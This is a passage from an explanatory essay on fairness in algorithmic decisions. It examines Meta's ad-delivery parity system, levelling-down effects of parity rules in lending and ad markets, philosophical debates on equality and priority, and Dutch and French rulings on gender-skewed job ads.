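The loss is not always as large as in the housing example. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found almost none in several real settings where agencies had to choose whom to help. The result held across different amounts of resources, periods and sizes of minority group. It extended their earlier work on choosing people in Los Angeles for social services meant to keep them out of jail. That work used a form of equality of opportunity, comparing recall (the share of people in need whom the programme selects) across groups.

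Such a result is plausible when many people have similar scores near the cut-off. Suppose a programme can help 100 people, and 50 of those it selects need help. It then replaces ten people who each have a 30% chance of needing help with ten from another group who each have a 28% chance. The expected number of selected people who need help falls by 0.2, or 0.4%. If the replacements each had a 5% chance, the number would fall by 2.5, or 5%.

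The total benefit lost to a fairness correction therefore depends on how many places must be reassigned and how much the people at the margin differ. LinkedIn's correction moved few places between candidates with similar prospects. In the housing table, the city has to reassign half of the homes to allocate them equally, and each reassigned home does half as much good as before. Differences in cost matter in the same way, since enrolling each Spanish speaker in the outreach example uses money that would have enrolled two English speakers. Poor information about one group can also make its members look like worse choices than they are, as in Bachmat and Livni Navon's example.

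A trade-off can also look negligible because the measure is incomplete. Rodolfa and colleagues measured accuracy, or how well a programme finds the right people, which may not capture how much its help achieves. When both groups in the housing example have a 70% risk, every split of the 100 homes is equally accurate at finding people at risk. But the homes prevent 20 cases of homelessness if they all go to group A and 40 if they all go to group B.

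Even when the total loss is small, individual people can lose a lot. LinkedIn's re-ranking moved the man who scored 0.80 down two places. If a city gives a home to one person instead of another who would benefit equally, the total benefit doesn't change, but the second person stays homeless.

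## Does a smaller gap mean that people are better off?

A woman who never sees a landlord's ad can't reply to it, and she can't know that men saw it more often, because each user sees only their own feed. This is the basic case for measuring who sees an ad. Ebadolahi, writing for the advocacy group Upturn, argues that platforms should deliver ads without discrimination because online ads have become an important way to find housing, jobs and credit. Measuring who sees an ad is also more practical than measuring outcomes, because Meta can count every showing but usually doesn't learn who rented the flat.

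The two published tests of the VRS don't show whether it helped anyone find a home. Meta measured the shuffle distance, and Imana and colleagues also measured reach and cost. Gelauff and colleagues' election ads offer some indirect evidence, since changing the audience clearly changed who voted. But voting is much easier than renting a flat, and voters don't compete with each other for a limited supply, as renters do.

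The effect of a single ad is probably small. Suppose the landlord's ad reaches 1,000 people and one viewer in fifty gets in touch. If women's share of the viewers rises from 40% to 50%, 100 more women see the ad and about two more contact the landlord. A skew matters more when it affects many ads in the same way, so that one group regularly hears about fewer flats.

Critics argue that the settlement specifies the metric badly, that any parity rule may fail to help the people it is meant for, and that group averages hide what happens to individuals. A better metric could fix the specification and show more about individuals, but it could do much less about a rule that drives advertisers away or leads a bank to make loans that people can't repay.

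### Meeting the targets without reaching more people

Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that a platform shows once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. If men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, the shuffle distance is zero. It would be 49% if it were calculated from reach, because only one of the 101 viewers is a woman.

Nothing built into the VRS discourages milder versions of this. Its reward counts impressions, so the controller gets the same reward for showing an ad to the same woman again as for showing it to a new one. Reach fell when Imana and colleagues switched on the VRS, but higher prices could have caused the drop without any extra repetition.

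They recommend calculating the gap from reach, which would require changing the baseline too. In the earlier example with equal numbers of women and men, women's eligible ratio was 40% because they saw fewer ads. If the landlord's ad reached 50 women and 50 men, comparing its reach with that ratio would give a gap of 10%, even though it reached both groups equally. Reach can also be misleading on its own. An ad that 100 women see once and 100 men see ten times has equal reach, but the men are more likely to notice it. Publishing both measures would solve this.

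A second weakness is that coverage counts every ad equally, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. Meta could therefore meet its targets by correcting small ads and leaving the largest alone. To estimate how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues sampled political ads that ran in the United States in 2024 and had at least 300 impressions each. The paper gives the sample size as both 32,867 and 32,967. Together, the ads had 1.3 billion impressions.

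| Ads that the race target lets Meta leave out | Share of impressions, if Meta leaves out the largest ads | Share of impressions, if it chooses at random |
|---|---|---|
| 19% (10% threshold) | 78.9% | 19% |
| 39% (5% threshold) | 90.3% | 39% |

This scenario is hypothetical and assumes that housing ads vary in size about as much as political ads. Guidehouse's results are mildly reassuring, since coverage in 2024 was slightly higher for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for all ads with at least 300. But the category of ads with more than 1,000 impressions is very broad. The largest 19% of the political ads had about 165,000 impressions each, and Meta could neglect ads of that size without much effect on the overall figure.

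Imana and colleagues propose setting separate coverage targets for ads of different sizes, perhaps using Meta's existing "small" and "large" advertiser categories. They also want the outside reviewer to check whether the ads that miss the threshold tend to be large. Weighting each ad by its impressions would be simpler, but Meta could then neglect small ads. In the political sample, it could almost meet an 81% target by correcting only the largest 19% of ads, while small landlords' ads stayed as skewed as before.

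Ebadolahi adds that the VRS doesn't protect against discrimination based on a combination of characteristics. Suppose Black men, Black women, white men and white women each make up a quarter of the eligible audience. If half of an ad's showings go to Black men and half to white women, the distance is zero for both race and gender, yet no Black woman or white man sees the ad. Comparing all four groups at once gives a distance of 50%. But two genders and four racial categories make eight groups, some of them small, so chance and wrong labels would cause larger errors.

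### Upturn's minimum standards

Ebadolahi proposes seven standards for delivering ads for economic opportunities:

- Focus on how many people an ad reaches, not just on impressions.
- Cover ads with large budgets or audiences as well as small ones.
- Avoid levelling down.
- Show advertisers what compliance costs, and raise their costs as little as possible.
- Set measurable goals that don't depend on how the platform delivered ads in the past.
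- Give independent auditors the data they need.
- Ask users what opportunity ads they want instead of relying on the platform's judgement of relevance.

The standards would apply to every protected characteristic and to more kinds of ads, including those for insurance, education and health care. Ebadolahi concludes that the VRS falls short.

Most of these standards would make it harder to meet a target in ways that help no one. The standard about past delivery is a criticism of the eligible ratio, which would fall for any group that the platform showed fewer ads of all kinds.

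Giving users the ads they ask for could conflict with parity. Imana and colleagues suggest letting people turn off relevance optimisation for housing, employment and credit ads while keeping it for entertainment and shopping. If more women than men asked for housing ads and the platform complied, the shuffle distance could rise, but the larger gap would probably mean that more people were getting what they wanted.

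### How both groups can lose

Parity concerns the difference between two groups, and that difference can shrink while both groups lose. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, study how this can happen when a program sorts people into those who get a positive decision, such as a loan, and those who don't. They define a group's welfare as:

group welfare = members who get a positive decision ÷ all members of the group

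Suppose a bank must choose between two rules, one based on income and one on savings, and apply the same rule to everybody.

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income rule | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Savings rule | 35% | 30% | 5 points |

If the income rule predicts repayment better, the bank uses it. A regulator who limits the gap to 10 points forces the bank to switch to the savings rule, and both groups get fewer loans. The bank can't just approve more people in B, because any change to the rule affects both groups.

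The program that Hu and Chen study can choose from many more rules but has a similar limitation. It is a linear support vector machine, which separates positive from negative decisions with one straight boundary for both groups. Hu and Chen gradually tighten a limit on disparity and track what happens to each person. Once the limit affects the choice of boundary, each further tightening worsens the program's fit to its data, but neither group necessarily gains. On the Adult dataset, a standard set of census records for predicting income, the groups' welfare rose and fell as the limit tightened. Some stricter limits left at least one of men, women and the decision-maker worse off and none of them better off.

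Part of this result comes from how the program measures disparity. The actual gap in approvals is hard to optimise, so Hu and Chen use a common substitute, the covariance between people's group and their distance from the decision boundary. Tightening the limit on this covariance can move the boundary slightly without changing any decisions, or it can take approval away from one person while nobody gains it. If that person belongs to the group with fewer approvals, the actual gap grows as the covariance shrinks. Hu and Chen show the same pattern with many other substitutes.

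The outlook for the group with the lower approval rate is better if the bank can set a separate threshold for each group. Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, prove that requiring equal approval rates then never lowers that group's rate, because the most profitable common rate lies between the two original rates. Everyone in the group who would have got a loan without the rule still gets one.

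This protects the group from harm but doesn't guarantee it a benefit. In the earlier example where equal rates led the platform to show an ad to nobody, group B was no worse off because it had no showings to lose.

The guarantee can also fail if the regulator equalises the wrong thing. In a version of Ben-Porat and colleagues' example, a bank earns $1 on each repaid loan and loses $2 on each default. Group A has 200 people who each have a 75% chance of repaying and 100 who each have a 25% chance. Group B has 100 people who will certainly repay and 200 who certainly won't.

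| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Loans without a rule | 200 | 100 |
| Share of those who would repay who get a loan | 86% | 100% |
| Loans under equality of opportunity | 200 | 86 |

Equality of opportunity requires the two percentages to match. Raising A's would mean lending to people who will probably default, so the bank instead cuts B's, even though B already had fewer loans. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that a rule can't cause this kind of harm as long as the regulator knows which group is worse off, even if the regulator misjudges how much people value a loan.

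If people value seeing the ad itself, this result supports statistical parity. But the result applies to a single decision-maker with ideal thresholds, while the VRS uses a fixed multiplier in an auction where other advertisers can respond.

### When advertisers leave

*Parity in Markets* (Peysakhovich, Kroer and Usunier, 2022) studies parity rules in a Fisher market, a model in which buyers with fixed budgets compete for a limited supply and prices adjust until supply equals demand. The paper proves that a platform can enforce many fairness rules by taxing or subsidizing particular purchases. The size of each tax or subsidy depends on how strongly the rule restricts what buyers would otherwise choose.

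In one of their examples, here in dollars, two employers and two shops have $1 each to spend on ad slots.

| | Value of all women's slots | Value of all men's slots | Buys without a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | $1.50 | $0.40 | A third of the women's slots |
| Employer 2 | $0.40 | $1.50 | A third of the men's slots |
| Shop 1 | $5.00 | $2.00 | Two thirds of the women's slots |
| Shop 2 | $2.00 | $5.00 | Two thirds of the men's slots |

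Each employer advertises to only one gender, but women and men see job ads equally often. The platform then requires each employer to buy as many women's slots as men's. It could do this by charging employer 1 an extra 55 cents for the women's slots and 55 cents less for the men's, and doing the reverse for employer 2.

With less competition from employers, each group's slots now cost $1 before the tax or subsidy. Employer 1 would pay $1.55 for women's slots worth $1.50, or $0.45 for men's slots worth $0.40, so it buys neither. Employer 2 also buys none, for the same reason. Nobody sees a job ad any more, and the shops get all the slots without spending more.

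Such a loss would not appear in Meta's coverage figures, which include only ads that ran. The example is more extreme than the VRS, which allows some gap and doesn't require advertisers to buy slots they don't want. But if the VRS raises costs by about 12%, as in the experiments, some landlords may advertise less. The experiments used fixed budgets, so they can't show whether this happens.

A parity rule can also hurt people whose group gets more of the good. In another of Peysakhovich and colleagues' examples, four job candidates with equal budgets compete for the attention of two recruiters. Recruiter 1 must give half of their attention to each group. The benefit in the table includes each candidate's unspent budget.

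| Candidate | Value of recruiter 1 | Value of recruiter 2 | Share of recruiter 1, before and after | Benefit, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2 | 1 | 17%, 38% | 1.00, 1.00 |
| A2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0%, 12% | 1.12, 1.00 |
| B1 | 3 | 2 | 42%, 25% | 1.50, 1.33 |
| B2 | 3 | 2 | 42%, 25% | 1.50, 1.33 |

Group A's share of recruiter 1's attention rises from 17% to 50%, so the rule fully succeeds by its own measure. But A1 gives up as much value as it gains from the extra attention. A2, who had relied on recruiter 2, now faces more competition there because the B candidates get less of recruiter 1's attention. Guaranteeing group A at least half of recruiter 1's attention has exactly the same effect, so replacing equality with a minimum share doesn't always avoid the problem.

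*Parity in Markets* states that several proposed rules can hurt the groups they are meant to help. A later version, *Implementing Fairness Constraints in Markets Using Taxes and Subsidies*, is more cautious. It finds few guarantees about who gains or loses, and acknowledges that many of its counterexamples are worst cases. Peysakhovich and colleagues want platforms to study these side effects before choosing a rule, but they don't oppose intervention. That seems a fair conclusion, since the examples show that harm is possible but not how common it is.

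### Loans that people can't repay

Getting more of a good can itself be harmful. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model a bank whose loans change people's credit scores. In their simulation, a score rises by 75 points if the borrower repays and falls by 150 after a default:

expected change = 75 × chance of repaying − 150 × chance of defaulting

A loan therefore raises a person's expected score only if their chance of repaying is above two thirds. If the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it will lend only when that chance is at least 80%.

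Suppose a group of 100 people includes 20 with a 90% chance of repaying, 20 with a 75% chance, 40 with a 50% chance and 20 with a lower chance. The bank lends first to the people most likely to repay.

| Loans to the group | Average change in score across the group |
|---|---|
| 20 | +10.5 |
| 40 | +14.3 |
| 60 | +6.8 |
| 80 | −0.8 |

Without a parity rule, the bank makes 20 loans to the disadvantaged group. A rule that raises the number to 40 helps the group. At 60 loans, the group's average score still rises, but by less than it would have without the rule, and at 80 it falls. Liu and colleagues prove that statistical parity and equality of opportunity can each lead to improvement, no change or decline. Too much lending is most likely when the disadvantaged group is small, because the bank would then rather raise that group's lending rate than give up profitable loans in the larger group.

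Liu and colleagues tested the model on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with Black borrowers making up 18% of the population. When a default cost the bank four times what it earned from repayment, equal lending rates lowered the Black group's average score. When a default cost ten times as much as repayment earned, the bank lent more cautiously to everyone, and equal rates no longer lowered that average. Equality of opportunity didn't lower it in either case. But they also prove that equality of opportunity can lead a bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would without any rule, so these results aren't a general reason to prefer it.

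These results depend on the bank's predictions being right. If the bank underestimates how reliably a group repays, parity corrects part of the mistake and is more likely to help. The model also assumes that the average score of people who are refused a loan does not change.

Other models include longer-term benefits. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes a model, also by Hu and Chen, in which statistical parity in a temporary labour market leads to a fairer permanent one. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of predictions that change what they predict, gives the delayed effects described by Liu and colleagues as an example.

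Liu and colleagues suggest that the bank directly maximise the disadvantaged group's average score while giving up only a limited amount of profit. In the table, it would make 40 loans if it could afford to. This approach requires a good model of how loans affect people. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) offers a method that doesn't require the exact relationship to be known in advance, but does require data on how past applicants fared.

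The argument applies less strongly to ads. Liu and colleagues mention that people who see an ad for something that doesn't interest them may become even less interested, but this harm is minor compared with defaulting on a loan. They also point to harm from showing a group too few ads. In the 1980s, advertisers aimed computers at men, which arguably contributed to the gender gap in computing. Parity in housing ads therefore seems unlikely to hurt people by showing them too many ads. Credit ads are a harder case because some of the extra viewers may take out loans they can't repay.

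### What happens to individuals?

A group's average can improve while some of its members lose a lot. In the lending example, moving from 20 loans to 40 raises the group's average score, but about five of the 20 extra borrowers default and lose 150 points each. Liu and colleagues leave such differences between individuals to future work.

Meta calculates the gap separately for each ad, so it doesn't show how much a person has missed overall. A woman who misses the landlord's ad but sees ten other housing ads has lost little, while a woman who sees no housing ads may have lost a great deal. Both count the same in the gap for the landlord's ad. Measuring reach instead of impressions would not change this, because the same heavy users could be the people each ad reaches.

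A platform could instead report how many eligible people in each group saw no housing ads in a month. In the example with two employers, a similar measure for job ads would have shown equal access before the rule and none afterwards. The housing measure would also be harder to satisfy by showing ads repeatedly to the same people or correcting only the small campaigns. Wrong racial labels would still distort it, and it would not show whether viewers could afford the advertised flats.

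Finding out whether the ads help people get homes would take a different kind of study. Meta could repeat its randomised test of the VRS and then survey the people who contacted the landlords, much as Gelauff and colleagues surveyed voters, to learn who rented a flat.

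## Is equality between groups worth having when nobody gains?

In an earlier example, a platform had to show an ad to two groups at the same rate and chose to show it to nobody. Four people in group A lost the ad, and nobody in group B gained it. Hardly anyone would defend this choice overall, but philosophers disagree about whether the resulting equality is worth anything. If it is worth nothing, a metric that measures only the gap between groups can show an improvement when nothing has improved.

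### The levelling-down objection

Derek Parfit named the objection in a 1991 lecture. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, distinguishes two kinds of egalitarian. Telic egalitarians believe that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Deontic egalitarians believe that people should sometimes distribute things equally for another reason, such as justice. The objection applies to the telic view and runs roughly as follows:

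1. If inequality is bad in itself, its disappearance is an improvement in at least one way, however it comes about.
2. Inequality can disappear because the better-off lose something and nobody gains.
3. A change of that kind is not an improvement in any way.
4. Therefore, inequality is not bad in itself.

Parfit imagines a world in which some people are blind and others can see. Blinding everyone would remove the inequality without helping the blind. Taking one eye from each sighted person to give sight to a blind person would be different, because the blind person would gain. Parfit is inclined to accept a version of that policy for newborn twins.

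Egalitarians can reply that they would never blind anyone, because they also care about how well off people are. This doesn't answer the objection, because the third premise holds that equality achieved in this way has no value at all, so the loss of sight has nothing to outweigh. Parfit (2012) later stressed that a moral theory can reach the right verdict overall and still be wrong about which facts make an outcome better or worse.

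One argument for the third premise is that an outcome can't be worse in any way if it is worse for nobody. Parfit calls this the person-affecting claim. He finds it less convincing than the objection itself, so he doesn't rely on it. He concludes that the objection has great force but isn't decisive.

### Temkin's reply

Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that the objection gets much of its force from the person-affecting claim, which he calls "the Slogan". The full Slogan is that one situation can't be better or worse than another in any respect unless it is better or worse for somebody.

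In Temkin's main counterexample to the Slogan, saints live equally well in two worlds, but the worst murderers live better than the saints in the first world and badly in the second. The first world isn't worse for anybody, yet many people would say something is wrong with it. The Slogan also has trouble with decisions that affect who will be born. If one generation uses up resources, and its choices also change which children exist later, those children can't complain that they would otherwise have been better off, because they would not have existed. Using up the resources still seems worse in some respect.

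These examples weaken the Slogan, but they don't show that equality has value when nobody gains. A person could believe that murderers deserve to live badly and still see nothing good in everyone being blind. Temkin accepts the uncomfortable implication of his view that a world where everyone is blind is better in one respect than one where only some people are. He adds that equality isn't all that matters, "but it matters some".

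Temkin also mentions, but doesn't pursue, the compromise that equality might have value of its own in some situations and none in others, such as when everyone is blind. An egalitarian who took this view could object to unequal access to housing ads without seeing anything good in a platform that shows them to nobody.

### Four principles and three allocations

Parfit's alternative is the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. He compares this with breathing at high altitude, which is hard because the air is thin and would be just as hard if nobody lived lower down. On this view, a poor person's needs would be just as urgent if nobody were rich, so levelling down achieves nothing.

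Maximin, the max-min rule mentioned earlier, gives absolute priority to the people at the bottom. It resembles John Rawls's principle for the basic institutions of a society. Sufficiency is a test of whether everyone has enough. Crisp (2003), in *Equality, priority, and compassion*, objects that the priority view can favour small benefits for people who are well off over much larger benefits for others. A sufficiency threshold avoids this because nobody above it has a special claim.

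Suppose a city can run its housing service in three ways. The first three rows of the table show how well off people in two equally large groups would be under each, and the total for both groups. Each unit is an equally large benefit, whoever receives it. For simplicity, everyone within a group is equally well off.

| | Unequal and high | Equal and low | Slightly unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 | 20 | 50 |
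| Group B | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 110 | 40 | 90 |
| Gap | 70 | 0 | 10 |
| Level of the worst-off group | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Mild priority (sum of square roots) | 14.0 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| Stronger priority (product) | 1,800 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Groups with at least 30 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A rule that considers only the gap ranks the equal and low allocation first. Every other measure in the table ranks the slightly unequal allocation above it, since both groups gain. The harder choice is between the slightly unequal allocation and the unequal and high one. Maximin ranks the slightly unequal allocation higher. The priority view could rank either higher, depending on how much extra weight the worse-off receive. Under sufficiency, the answer depends on the threshold. If people need 30, only the slightly unequal allocation gives everyone enough. If they need 60, only the unequal and high allocation gives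 anyone enough, and it does so for half of them.

Most egalitarians would also care about the total. One simple way to combine the two concerns is:

score = total − weight × gap

With a weight of 0.5, the scores are 75, 40 and 85, so the slightly unequal allocation scores highest. With any weight below 1, levelling down lowers the score, because each unit that A loses reduces the total by more than it improves the equality term. Parfit calls people with this kind of view moderate egalitarians. They can still prefer equality to a larger total when the worse-off would lose from inequality. In one of his examples, they might prefer everyone being at 100 to half the people being at 70 and the other half at 200.

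Maximin doesn't choose between the unequal, high allocation and the equal, low one, because B has 20 in both. Parfit finds three inconsistent answers to this kind of case in Rawls's book, but thinks Rawls's main arguments support letting A have more when this doesn't make B worse off. The same choice arose in the ten-person ad example, where a floor of two showings per group gave A four and B two. Strict equality would take two showings from A, while the version of maximin Parfit attributes to Rawls would let A keep them.

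Applying these principles to ads requires knowing who is worse off in life, which the ad's audience doesn't show. Suppose wealthy users see a landlord's ad less often than poor ones. The shuffle distance counts this as a shortfall for the wealthy group, but neither the priority view nor maximin gives wealthy people a special claim to see more housing ads.

### Strict equality by default

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers have unintentionally adopted a strict form of egalitarianism. They usually want to help disadvantaged groups, but they measure fairness as a difference between groups. An algorithm designed to reduce that difference can do so equally well by making one group better off or the other worse off.

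They explain how this happens with cancer screening. Suppose a system detects 60% of future lung cancers among Black patients and 80% among white patients. The hospital raises the rate for Black patients to 70% by treating some uncertain cases as high risk. Raising it further would cause too many false alarms. The hospital could still close the gap by lowering the rate for white patients to 70%, but the system would then miss ten more of every hundred cancers among them, and no Black patient would benefit.

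Parity can be met without any group gaining because it requires equal rates but doesn't specify what the rate should be. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran introductory examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, enforcing parity raised results for the worse-off group and lowered them for the better-off one. These examples show that better-off groups lose, but they are weaker evidence that the losses are pointless, because the worse-off group gained. Stronger evidence comes from a computer vision analysis that Mittelstadt and colleagues cite, in which most of the methods tested narrowed the gap in recall by lowering average recall for every group.

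Their proposal, a minimum rate for every group, would let the hospital require at least 70% recall and leave white patients at 80%. A minimum of 80% would help Black patients more but cause more false alarms. Someone has to choose the minimum, whereas under a parity rule the shared rate depends in practice on what the developer is optimising, such as accuracy or profit.

Temkin's argument offers only a limited defence of existing metrics. Even if equality always has some value, a metric that considers only equality can't show whether it was worth the losses it caused. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept gap measures as warnings that a system may be harming a group, but they object to choosing a system because its gap is small. They also criticise the usual practice of reporting only the difference between groups, which doesn't show whether either group became worse off. Meta's coverage figures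 have the same problem.

The case for minimum standards is weaker when the supply is fixed. A hospital can find more cancers in one group without missing more in another, but a city with 100 homes can raise one group's share only by lowering another's. Taking from the better-off group may then help the worse-off one, and the dispute is about how much priority the worse-off should have.

### Can unequal treatment wrong people without harming them?

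The principles so far judge an allocation by how well off people are. Another view is that discrimination can wrong people even if it leaves them no worse off. Suppose a building has two identical entrances, and the landlord tells Black tenants to use one and white tenants the other. Nobody has to walk further, but most people would still object.

Deborah Hellman argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that such a rule is wrong because it demeans people, meaning that it treats them as having less moral worth than others. In her account, whether a rule demeans people depends on its social meaning and the power of whoever imposes it. It can do so without a bad motive and without anyone feeling insulted. Separate entrances for tenants with odd and even flat numbers would not demean anyone, because that division has no comparable history.

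In *Faces of Inequality* (2020), Sophia Moreau argues that discrimination fails to treat people as equals in several ways. It can keep a group subordinate or deny its members something they need to take part in society as equals. It can also restrict what Moreau calls deliberative freedom, the freedom to make choices without constantly having to consider how others will react to one's sex or race.

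These arguments defend measuring each ad separately better than any argument about total welfare does. Suppose a platform shows 90% of its mechanic job ads to men and 90% of its nursery teacher job ads to women. The platform is sorting people into jobs by sex, which helps to maintain a division that has long kept women out of certain trades. If there are equally many of both ads, men and women still see the same number of job ads, so a count of people who missed out on job ads altogether might show no problem. The shuffle distance for each ad would detect the sorting.

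The argument doesn't justify every way of making groups equal. When a federal court ruled that Jackson, Mississippi, could not segregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them, and the Supreme Court allowed this in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971). The closure gave Black and white residents equal access, because neither group could use the city's pools, but closing a pool to avoid sharing it can demean people as much as segregation does. Mittelstadt and colleagues similarly warn that levelling down can stigmatise people and weaken solidarity between groups.

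Elizabeth Anderson's *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) also starts from people's standing and arrives at something close to a minimum standard. Anderson thinks the point of equality is to end oppression and let people live together as equals. This requires that everyone have what they need to participate as an equal citizen, but it doesn't require equal shares of every good. A person can see fewer housing ads than a neighbour and still have equal standing.

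Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen defends a rival view in *Born Free and Equal?* (2013), that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does. The separate entrances can be wrong on this view too, since they would probably humiliate people and encourage further segregation. The two views differ most clearly when nobody ever finds out about the unequal treatment and it has no bad effects. If the treatment still seems wrong in that case, harm can't be the whole explanation.

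Ad delivery comes unusually close to this test because users see only their own feeds, so it is harder to argue that a skewed housing ad sends anyone a demeaning message. The objection to such an ad seems to rest mostly on harm, since people may miss out on a flat. The argument from standing adds more to the objection when job ads follow old stereotypes, particularly once researchers have made the pattern public.

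The cause of a gap also matters on some versions of the deontic view. Parfit imagines someone who is about to share out goods equally when a gust of wind scatters them unequally. If the only reason for sharing equally was to avoid favouritism, there is nothing to correct, because nobody showed any. Meta's metric does not distinguish between gaps caused by competitive spillover and gaps caused by predictions based on users' sex. Spillover is more like the wind, although the platform designed the auction and could change it.

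### The Dutch decision on job ads

On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had discriminated by gender in showing job ads to Facebook users in the Netherlands. Bureau Clara Wichmann requested the ruling with Global Witness, a campaign group that had tested the ad system. The Institute's opinions are not legally binding.

Global Witness advertised real vacancies from the job site Indeed, using gender-neutral words and pictures, according to Anadolu Ajansı. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, which gives results from several countries, reports that men made up 90.9% of the audience for jobs such as mechanic and women 78.6% for jobs such as preschool teacher.

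According to MediaLaws, the Institute reasoned that the evidence created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta then had to rebut. Meta acknowledged that its algorithm could use data on gender, but didn't refute the claim that this could promote stereotypes. The algorithm also learns from clicks, so it can reinforce existing patterns if nobody monitors it. The Institute concluded that this was indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts people of one gender at a particular disadvantage.

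The Institute also thought that Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). It didn't find age discrimination, which the complainants had also alleged. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

On these accounts, the finding was based on who saw the ads, without proof that any woman had lost a job or that women saw fewer job ads overall. This fits the view that sorting people by stereotype can itself be wrong. It also fits a harm-based view, because people who don't hear about a suitable vacancy lose an opportunity. The decision shows that skewed delivery can count as discrimination in law, but it doesn't settle why it is wrong.

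France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, reached a similar conclusion in October 2025, and Meta rejected it (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). The watchdog gave Meta three months to fix the problem, according to Anadolu Ajansı.

The Dutch institute had taken a similar approach to a dating app in 2023. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*, explain that the institute found the company justified in suspecting that its matching algorithm discriminated against dark-skinned users, and required the company to prevent this. Equal treatment may be hard to defend there by counting benefits alone, since giving one user a match may take one away from another.

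### Turning the principles into formulas

Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, links fairness criteria to philosophical theories to reveal the value judgements behind them. For example, an egalitarian who assumes that a favourable decision is worth the same to everybody arrives at statistical parity, because a group's average benefit is then the share of its members who receive a favourable decision.

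Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, drop the assumption of equal benefits. They separate three parties: the decision-maker, the people affected, and a social planner who judges how benefits are spread across groups. Each person's benefit depends on the decision and on how it turns out, such as whether a borrower repays. The planner averages these benefits within each group and can then apply different principles:

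egalitarian unfairness = the sum, over pairs of groups, of |one group's average benefit − the other's|

Rawlsian score = the average benefit of the worst-off group

Suppose a repaid loan benefits the borrower by 10 units and a default harms them by 20. Groups A and B have 100 people each. In A, 50 people apply, each with a 90% chance of repaying. In B, 50 people also apply, 35 with an 80% chance and 15 with a 50% chance.

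| Loans to A and B | Average benefit, A | Average benefit, B | Egalitarian unfairness | Rawlsian score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 3.50 | 0.65 | 2.85 | 0.65 |
| 50 and 35 | 3.50 | 1.40 | 2.10 | 1.40 |
| 20 and 35 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0 | 1.40 |

The first policy satisfies statistical parity but is the worst of the three on both of the new measures, because the 15 riskiest loans in B do more harm than good on average. Refusing them helps B. The third policy then takes 30 good loans away from A, which improves the egalitarian score further but leaves the Rawlsian score unchanged. Measuring benefits instead of decisions therefore doesn't avoid the levelling-down objection by itself, because whether the objection arises depends on which principle the planner applies to the benefits.

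The choice of principle can also change the cost to the decision-maker. Gupta and colleagues tested lending policies on a standard German credit dataset, measuring the lender's utility as expected interest minus losses from default. With separate policies for each group, the lender could do well by the Rawlsian measure and keep about 98% of its maximum utility. Eliminating egalitarian unfairness left it with less than 75%. Policies that decided some cases partly by chance gave better trade-offs under the egalitarian measure than fixed thresholds did.

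Gupta and colleagues don't regard the older metrics as flawed, since their own formulas reproduce some of those metrics under certain assumptions. They want the people involved to see the trade-offs before choosing a principle. Their position is milder than that of Mittelstadt and colleagues, who think levelling down can rarely be justified in practice.

All of these formulas depend on knowing what a decision is worth to the people it affects. In the lending example, if the borrower lost 10 units from a default instead of 20, the 15 riskiest loans would no longer lower B's average. The values may also differ between groups. Gupta and colleagues point out that a rejection can do more damage to people with few alternatives.

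Some principles need less of this information than others. To apply a minimum standard, a planner needs to know only whether people are above or below it. To apply maximin, the planner must identify the worst-off group and the policy that leaves the worst-off group at the highest level, but doesn't need to know by how much. The egalitarian formula and the priority view both need each benefit measured on a scale that is comparable between people. A platform that records only views and clicks has no such scale, so it would have to ask people what the ads were worth to them or make an assumption, as anyone using statistical parity does.
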